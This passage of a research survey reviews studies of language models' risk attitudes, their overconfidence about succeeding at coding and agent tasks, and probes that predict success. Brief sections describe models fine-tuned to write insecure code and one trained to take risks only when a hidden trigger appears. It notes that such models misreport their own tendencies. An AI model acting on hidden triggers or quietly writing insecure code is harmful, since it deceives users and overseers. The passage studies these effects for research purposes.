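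| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on all layers | 100% | 82% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% |
| Constant vector taken from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% |
| Constant vector trained directly | 100% | 87% |

*Share of answers that matched the trained behaviour*

The insecure code column comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The researchers trained it to write code with security flaws, then asked it how secure its code was. A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so finding that vector in it is expected. The more informative result is that adding a constant amount of the vector works about as well as varying the amount with the input. However, every method scores 100% on risky choices, so the risky choices column can't be used to tell the methods apart.

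### An internal change or a learned phrase

The training data contained no such self-descriptions, so the model did not memorize its own. The steering results also show that changing the model's hidden states is enough to produce the self-description. The change is therefore internal in a stronger sense than, for example, a model learning to add "I am confident" to its answers.

But the results don't show that the model inspects its own behaviour. If a vector makes "cautious" more likely everywhere, it should also make the model more likely to choose "safety" over "risk", whoever the question is about. The numerical rating is harder to explain this way, although a vector that makes "lower" and "less" more likely might also make low numbers more likely. A better test would be to ask the altered model about a stranger's attitude to risk. If it called the stranger cautious too, its answers about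 itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Bozoukov and colleagues compared the directions for risky choices and insecure code within the same Qwen model. The directions were close to unrelated, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. When the researchers applied the insecure-code vectors to questions about risk, only 10% to 11% of the answers described a risk-seeking model. So not every strong trained vector makes a model call itself risk-seeking. The result also suggests that fine-tuning did not activate a general ability in the model to report on itself. The vector seems to represent the trained behaviour, and the model can use it both to choose and to answer questions. The researchers suggest that such models may be adopting context-dependent "personas" without any unified self-awareness.

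Self-description also failed in a study by Wang, Engels and colleagues, who trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trained model followed this rule almost perfectly on new choices, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a rule. Betley and colleagues had more success with their models, but asking an agent about its attitude to risk may still miss a tendency that appears only in certain situations.

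Self-reports are much less reliable for traits that come from a developer's ordinary training. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about tendencies such as refusing too often. He compared their answers with 2,500 samples of their behaviour, rated by 151 people. The average correlation between self-reports and rated behaviour was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Mistral's combined version showed a similar gap. When it was told to be risk-loving, its self-rating rose but its bets stayed at zero. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), whose four tasks include risk-taking, attributes self-reports and behaviour to a shared state inside the model but does not identify where the link between them arises or breaks down.

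### Risk aversion estimated from choice probabilities

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter, rather than relying on self-reports. For seven models with public weights, they avoided sampling by reading each letter's score directly from the network. For five proprietary models, they estimated the probabilities from about 20 repeated answers per pair of portfolios.

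They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, is worth

V = μ − a × (σ² + μ²)

where a positive a means risk aversion. The log odds of choosing one portfolio over the other are then κ times the difference in V. Estimating a and κ separately keeps a model's attitude apart from how sharply it chooses. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar values of a, at 0.0045 and 0.0048, but κ was 1.48 for Gemma and 0.16 for Llama. If one portfolio is better by one unit of V, Gemma would choose it 81% of the time and Llama only 54%.

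All twelve models were risk-averse, with values of *a* between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. A model takes the riskier one if its *a* is below about 0.0046, so Qwen3 8B, at 0.003, would take it, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, would not. The study tested the released chat versions of the public-weight models but no base models, so the results do not show whether post-training made the models risk-averse.

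Buchanan and Foster next fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards two preset values of a. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log odds that the target value implied and trained the model to match them, penalizing large differences. Unlike SFT on chosen letters, this method teaches the model the strength of each preference directly.

| Target a | Estimated a after training | Standard error |
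|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 (risk-averse) | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but going by the standard errors, both fall outside by a tiny amount. Both targets were below the model's estimated risk aversion before fine-tuning, 0.0091, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model less risk-averse by a chosen amount. It did not test whether fine-tuning can also make a model more risk-averse.

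### Preferences that shift with presentation

A preference between portfolios should depend on the portfolios, not on how the question presents them. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk than the other, the models always gave it the higher probability, and their rankings rarely formed cycles.

The position of the options was a greater problem. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one letter. To measure how much this affected choices between different portfolios, Buchanan and Foster swapped the options and counted how often a model chose the same position again. Models never did this when one portfolio was clearly better, but they did it in 14% of cases where they had to trade return against risk and in 42% of cases where the two options had equal estimated value. The bias therefore affected the choices that are supposed to depend on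 risk attitude.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both original ones also changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The researchers scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Even the wording of the question changed the estimates of a. The researchers tried a compact version of the prompt and one with more neutral wording:

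| Model | Original wording | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

The compact prompt made Llama 3.1 8B almost risk-neutral, while Gemma 4 barely changed. Changing a few words in the prompt had nearly the same effect on Llama as fine-tuning it towards a = 0.0001. The wording tests covered only the original models, so the fine-tuned models' attitudes to risk might also change with the prompt.

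The fine-tuned models were more consistent on some tests. The version with the 0.0001 target scored 0.99 for treating identical portfolios alike and 0.95 for ignoring a worse third option, but its training had directly penalized both kinds of error. An earlier version of the training, without those penalties, produced the same risk aversion but scores of only 0.61 and 0.36. A model can therefore reach its target for risk aversion while its choices still depend heavily on irrelevant features of the question.

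Two studies of models not fine-tuned for risk suggest how far a model's default attitude to risk carries over from one task to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), Sun, Min and colleagues had six models fly a simulated drone, triage patients and invest money. Each model rated the risk it saw before choosing an action, so the researchers could compare actions at the same rated level of risk. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The order of the five can stay the same even if each model's level of caution changes with the task.

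Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a currency with no outside value, and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the two when the sure amount was 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 when it was 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the offers moved in one-token steps. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same answers however the question was phrased, while Claude Opus 5 varied more. The researchers suspect that newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value. As evidence, older models came closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned in writing first or saw all the sure amounts at once. A move towards risk neutrality could therefore reflect better use of arithmetic rather than a greater appetite for risk.

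But the same models didn't apply that rule everywhere. In gambles for dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected payoff was $10, but gave up about 8% of the expected payoff to avoid risk when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at the smaller payoff and 24% at the larger one. It also mattered who received the payoff. Claude Opus 5 was indifferent at 9.1 tokens when it played for itself, but at 8.0 when it played for a human.

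## Agents that predict whether they will succeed

In a practical task, unlike in a lottery prompt, an agent isn't told the odds, so it has to estimate its own chance of success. Researchers have measured how inaccurate these estimates are in coding agents and tested whether models' decisions depend on their confidence.

### Confidence before a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first used 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had the model write the code and checked whether it worked.

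Every Llama, GPT and Claude model in the test predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still ranked tasks better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success. Among Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at ranking tasks, although most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

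The researchers switched off written reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. The estimates might be more accurate if the model could reason first.

### Contracts in which failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, keeping its earlier decisions, code and results in the prompt. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code, and neither gained nor lost money if it declined.

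The researchers drew on 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable, so that every contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. Accepting every contract or declining every contract earned nothing on average. A model that knew which tasks it could solve would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract.

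Suppose a risk-neutral agent puts its chance of success at p. It expects to earn

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

and should accept if p is above 0.5. If it states 80%, the contract looks worth 60 cents, so it accepts. But if it succeeds on only 30% of the tasks it rates this highly, it loses an average of 40 cents on each. Accepting was the right choice given the estimate, and the loss comes entirely from the estimate.

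The equal stakes kept losses from overconfidence fairly small in this experiment, since a model that accepted every contract broke even. If failure had cost $3, the same model would have lost an average of $1 per contract. The break-even probability would have been 75%, so an agent that stated 80% would still have accepted.

The models differed in how much they learned from failure. GPT-4.1 stayed about as overconfident as before, and its average profit remained near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. Every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%.

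These gains came mainly from declining more contracts, with little improvement in ranking them by chance of success. Average profit per contract, in dollars, is half the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts minus half the share of unsolvable contracts that it accepts. A model that accepts everything earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the contracts it is most confident about include 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, accepting only those earns it 20 cents with no improvement in ranking. Correcting overconfidence would therefore recover only part of the possible 50 cents, because the other 30 require better ranking.

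A model also needed little information about its own abilities to choose well in the experiment. Either all the models had solved a given task or all had failed it, so it was enough to identify which tasks were hard for models in general.

### Whether the choices follow from the estimates

To test whether the models acted on their stated estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. In each group, they found the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but poor because the estimates were too optimistic.

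They also used the cut-offs to estimate utility functions. An agent with wealth w and a cut-off of p is indifferent when

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A cut-off of 50% means the agent is risk-neutral. At 70%, losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as much as gaining one. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse at every level of wealth. Their risk aversion helps explain how a small drop in confidence could make a model decline many more contracts. An agent with a cut-off of 70% accepts a contract if it estimates its chance of success at 80% but declines if its estimate is 65%, even though 65% may still be an overestimate. Risk aversion therefore partly made up for the models' overconfidence.

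The evidence for rational choice is weaker than it first appears. The researchers count it as a sign of rationality that every model's utility rose with its wealth, but this follows from their equation. Rearranging it gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

so if one extra dollar adds utility, every other dollar must add some too, as long as the cut-offs lie between 0 and 1. The consistency of the cut-offs is better evidence, though a model that accepts nearly everything will fit a low cut-off whatever drives its decisions. The models also wrote the estimate immediately before the decision, on the same line. That may have tied the two together more closely than in ordinary work, where nobody asks for a number first.

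The risk aversion has other possible explanations. The prompt included the instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", which could by itself raise the cut-off above 50%. Or a risk-neutral model might act on an internal estimate of 50% but state 70%. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides a decision.

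### Estimates made during longer tasks

An agent can revise its estimate of whether it will succeed as it works through a long task. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, with up to 70 tool calls per repair. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

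The researchers expected the estimates to improve, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they failed, so their estimates at first got better at separating the two, then became worse at it than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

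Kaddour and colleagues defined the quantity such agents are estimating as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | the information available)

An agent's estimate of its chance of success extends P(IK), the probability that "I know", from recalling an answer to completing a task with many steps. The agent could base this estimate on the task description, a record of half-finished work or a completed repair.

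Three models attempted 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test set. A separate copy of each model then estimated the chance of success at different stages. The copy could read the code but not run it.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
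| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The agents' estimates fell during the work by similar amounts whether or not the repair eventually succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). A system that stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful repairs as well as failed ones.

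Confidence fell during these tasks but rose in the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent about its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had another copy of the model read the record and look for signs of confusion. The difference in confidence fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own, though neither experiment tested that explanation.

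Seeing the finished repair did not clearly help the models predict success either. For all three, AUROC was slightly higher for predictions made before the attempt than for those made in the ordinary review afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair needed the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, which then failed.

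Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 points on broken repairs and 11 on working ones, so the prompt mostly made the model more pessimistic. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on broken repairs than on working ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These agents did not act on their estimates, but a developer might, for example by automatically accepting any repair given at least a 70% chance of success. Across the three models, that rule would have accepted 72% of the broken repairs after ordinary review and 45% with the bug-finding prompt.

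### Terminal tasks in October 2026

More recent agents are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing code. One was GLM-5.2, a large model with public weights, and the other two were small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of success five times before starting. The researchers compared the average estimate with the results of up to 32 attempts.

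| Model | Success, easier set | Predicted minus actual | Success, harder set | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

On the easier set, all three models predicted success rates of roughly 77% to 86%, although their actual rates differed by as much as 31 percentage points. Much of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from succeeding often enough to nearly match its high predictions. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% success rate, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

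The Brier scores support this. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier set, but would have scored about 0.20 (0.728 × 0.272) if it had predicted its average success rate for every task. Tmax-9B scored about 0.30, and would have scored 0.25 with the same method. For both models, this constant forecast would have been slightly better than separate estimates, but it would not have helped in choosing between tasks.

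The small models were also poor at recognizing failure afterwards. Qwen3.5-9B solved another task in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

### Whether confidence drives the decision to answer

In the contract experiment, stated confidence and decisions were correlated, but the researchers did not change one to see whether the other changed too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, with the simpler decision of whether to answer a question or abstain.

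The researchers used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The model first had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen answer, corrected with a temperature fitted on other questions. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. They told the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

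GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. The confidence it had shown when it had to answer predicted which questions it would abstain on. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and each extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other feature the researchers measured, including how difficult the question was for GPT-4o. Most of the variation in its decisions remained unexplained.

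In the next phase, they steered Gemma 3 27B. To make the steering vector, they averaged the model's hidden states over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of new questions. Adding the vector to the middle layers at full strength reduced the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 53.7% with the vector added and 59.2% with it subtracted.

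The researchers estimate that 67% of the vector's effect came from shifting the model's confidence from abstaining towards the real answers, and 26% from changing how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The steering shows that something in Gemma's middle layers controls whether it answers, but doesn't clearly show that this is Gemma's belief about being right. The researchers chose the questions for the vector by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the vector may just represent a willingness to answer. The 67% figure has a similar problem. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so moving probability from "abstain" to an answer is almost the same as deciding to answer.

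A fourth phase varied the rule instead. The researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would always answer at that point, so GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. Raising the threshold made it abstain more often, and its original confidence still predicted which questions it answered.

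Together, the four phases are good evidence that confidence and a separate, adjustable threshold both affect whether these models answer. How far this generalizes is less certain. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and Gemma hardly responded to the threshold instruction until they reworded it.

In Gemma, hidden states just before the answer predicted the model's confidence well but its correctness only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). Once the researchers controlled for confidence, the information about correctness in those states did not help predict whether the model would abstain. If post-training makes a model more confident but no more accurate, and the model still abstains below the same confidence threshold, it will probably give more wrong answers.

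### How often current models guess

The model-testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they did not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It calculates

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

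The company calls this the "hallucination rate". Google's Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest rates, at 4%. The rate can change considerably between one developer's releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

A model can have a high rate without overestimating its knowledge. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and not answering earns nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, above 75%. A model that correctly estimates its chance at 30% would guess under the first rule and abstain under the other two. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests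 with no penalty for errors have encouraged developers to build models that attempt everything.

The company's own net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it did not get right. A model can guess often when it doesn't know the answer and still get a high net score if it usually does know. Some wrong answers will be firm misconceptions rather than guesses, and the guessing rate does not distinguish between them.

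### The missing comparison between training stages

Almost all of these experiments tested finished models, so they show that agents are overconfident but not whether preference training is the cause. Kumaran and colleagues found that models differed widely in how readily they abstained. They say it is an open question whether RLHF, other training objectives or something else causes the differences.

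The terminal tasks allow a rare before-and-after comparison, because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. On the easier set, that training raised actual success by 13 points while predicted success fell by about 3, so the gap between them shrank mostly because the agent became more skilled. On the harder set, actual success rose by 10 points and predicted success fell by about 7. In this case, training an agent to be more capable made it less overconfident. But Qwen3.5-9B had already been post-trained, and Suvarna and colleagues were not testing the effect of preference training.

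The contract experiment would be a good test if researchers ran it on the same model after SFT, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. If stated confidence rose faster than actual success while the cut-off stayed the same, the training would have changed the model's estimates or how it reports them. If the cut-off fell but confidence did not, the model would have become more willing to take risks. Training also changes which tasks a model can solve, so the researchers would need to choose new solvable and unsolvable tasks at each stage.

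### Training agents on the outcome of the whole task

Training could also target the estimate directly, with a reward that includes confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this in October 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent carried out household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, it wrote an action and its confidence, c, that it would eventually complete the task. Once the attempt ended, every step in it received the same outcome Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward for confidence was based on the Brier score:

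1 − (c − Y)²

Hathidara added this to the ordinary reward for completing the task and trained the agent with GRPO, using six attempts per task. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which differed in how they weighted successes and how they encouraged the agent to vary its confidence. A control run rewarded only success and the correct output format.

| Training | Tasks completed | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Success among the most confident tenth of early steps |
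|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | 49% |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | 47% |
| Four versions of the confidence reward | 18.9–20.3% | 0.053–0.115 | 0.737–0.790 | 56–66% |

In the control run, reinforcement learning on task success left the agent's calibration almost unchanged, so it neither caused the agent's overconfidence nor corrected it. However, this training was too light to improve the agent's success rate, so longer runs could have a different effect.

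Much of the fall in ECE came from lower confidence overall. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always predicted 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so they did at best slightly better. The higher AUROC is stronger evidence that they learned something about which attempts would succeed.

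Hathidara then tested what the agents had learned by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. AUROC in the first three steps did not clearly improve on these comparisons. The agents had mainly learned to recognize earlier which tasks they tended to fail. At the first step, before any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In TextWorld, a second text-based environment, training improved predictions across attempts at the same task, but only during the first few steps.

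Better calibration did not make the agents' confidence more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. Hathidara kept only the half of the ALFWorld tasks in which each agent had shown the most confidence early on. The trained agents completed 35% to 36% of these tasks, and the untrained agent, whose calibration error was much larger, completed 36%.

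## Probes for expected success and for risk-taking

Probes and steering can help show whether training changed an agent's expectations, its reports or its attitude to risk. But a probe for expected success may detect only how hard a task is, and an activation direction that predicts large bets may not influence them.

### Success predicted before the answer begins

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. A chat template adds a few marker tokens after the user's question, and the hidden states at those tokens can carry information about the whole question. The researchers tried every combination of layer and marker token, then kept the one that worked best on validation questions.

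On maths problems, a linear probe of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's hidden states achieved an AUROC of 0.84 in predicting whether the model would succeed. Predictors that used only the question's words or only its length achieved 0.64 and 0.61, respectively. On coding problems, however, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model achieved 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 for the words alone.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the probes detect how hard a problem is for people or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from a school maths competition, where students' results measure human difficulty. Probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. The probe for the model's own success still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The hidden states therefore contain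 some information specific to this model, along with a stronger signal of what people find hard.

GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, has three settings for how long it reasons. Longer reasoning made its success harder to predict:

| Reasoning effort | Right answers | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
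| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, scored 0.76 at high effort. This suggests that the signal was still present in a form that a linear probe could not detect, but the evidence is mixed. When the probes predicted success rates on the competition problems, the linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the nonlinear probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. Lugoloobi and colleagues also say that each AUROC in the table is an average over three test sets. On one of these sets, the model got 28 of 30 questions right at high effort, so a third of each high-effort average depends on how a probe ranked two wrong answers.

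The weights were the same at every setting, so a probe can become much less accurate without any training. If a training stage also makes a model reason for longer, a lower AUROC afterwards could come from the longer reasoning rather than damage to the model's estimate.

### Neurons that predict reward

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the same kind of estimate in a small part of the hidden state. They call a single number in the hidden state a neuron. They predict the value of an unfinished answer, which is the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from that point. PPO trains a separate network to estimate this value.

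Their probe V reads the hidden state after each token. Training makes each prediction agree with the next one by minimizing the square of

δ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the text up to token t and γ is just below 1. At the end of the answer, the actual outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) replaces the first term. The outcome therefore reaches the earlier predictions step by step.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked. The probe's AUROC hardly changed even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons". Before the model began its answer, these neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. A linear probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.60, question length 0.62 and stated confidence 0.52. The comparison somewhat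 favours the value neurons, because the researchers report the result for these neurons at the best level of pruning. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both sets.

A related probe predicts how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. The researchers had each of three models write four candidates for every step and keep the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on maths problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when candidates were chosen at random. The four candidates at each step were for the same problem, so the probe must have detected more than the problem's difficulty.

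To test whether the network needs the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in the second layer of a Qwen2.5 7B model trained by reinforcement learning:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy with value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
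| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0%, and removing neurons chosen with a probe for the next token left it at 76.4%. The selected neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but the test does not show that they matter because they represent expected reward. A damaged network also has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution than in a short factual answer. In the fifth layer, the same operation reduced accuracy to 1.2%, which looks more like a broken model than one that has lost its estimate of success. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and mention that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A more direct test would be to raise or lower the value signal slightly and check whether the model becomes more willing to attempt a problem.

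They also compared Qwen2.5 7B before and after two different reinforcement learning runs. In each case, about 44% of the top 1% of value neurons were the same as in the base model, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so some of the signal was already present before reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the other 56% reflects a real change, because there is no figure for how much two probes of the same model would differ if fitted to different sampled answers.

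### Task difficulty and the failure of one run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 often reported for agent probes can come entirely from recognizing hard tasks. A probe that seems accurate enough to stop a failing run early may therefore be detecting only the difficulty of the task.

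In their example, an agent attempted two software repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A predictor that ignores what happens during a run could give every easy run a failure risk of 0.1 and every hard run 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs makes 100 pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the failed run has the higher risk score, with ties counting half. The failed run scores higher in the 81 pairs that match a hard failure with an easy success. The 18 pairs from the same task tie, and the remaining pair is in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90, but within either task it is exactly 0.5.

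In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the example, w is 18%. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, it was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure reveals almost nothing about which run of a task will fail. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor that used only how often the same model had failed its other runs of the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

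They then fitted linear probes to the hidden states of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after one, three, five and ten turns of a coding task. Each model had attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, close to the chance level of 0.5. A baseline that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at every stage, but it was also at chance within tasks.

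A faulty method does not explain these results. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1.0 when the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome, and stayed near 0.5 with random noise or shuffled labels. For Laguna, the data were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal. Predictors based on the visible record of a run improved as the task went on, from an AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten for the Llama models. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were also harder to predict in more capable models.

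The confound affects pre-answer probes differently. Every attempt at a task starts from the same prompt and therefore the same hidden states, so a pre-answer probe gives every attempt the same score. Its within-task AUROC is 0.5 however good its estimate is. The useful test is whether the probe predicts this model's success rate on a task better than the task's text or other models' success rates would.

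In a simulation using recorded runs and a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks with Qwen, while taking them in turn solved 53. Stopping runs early is more demanding. On the Laguna data, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to increase the number of tasks solved, but the early monitors tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

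### A slot machine that loses money

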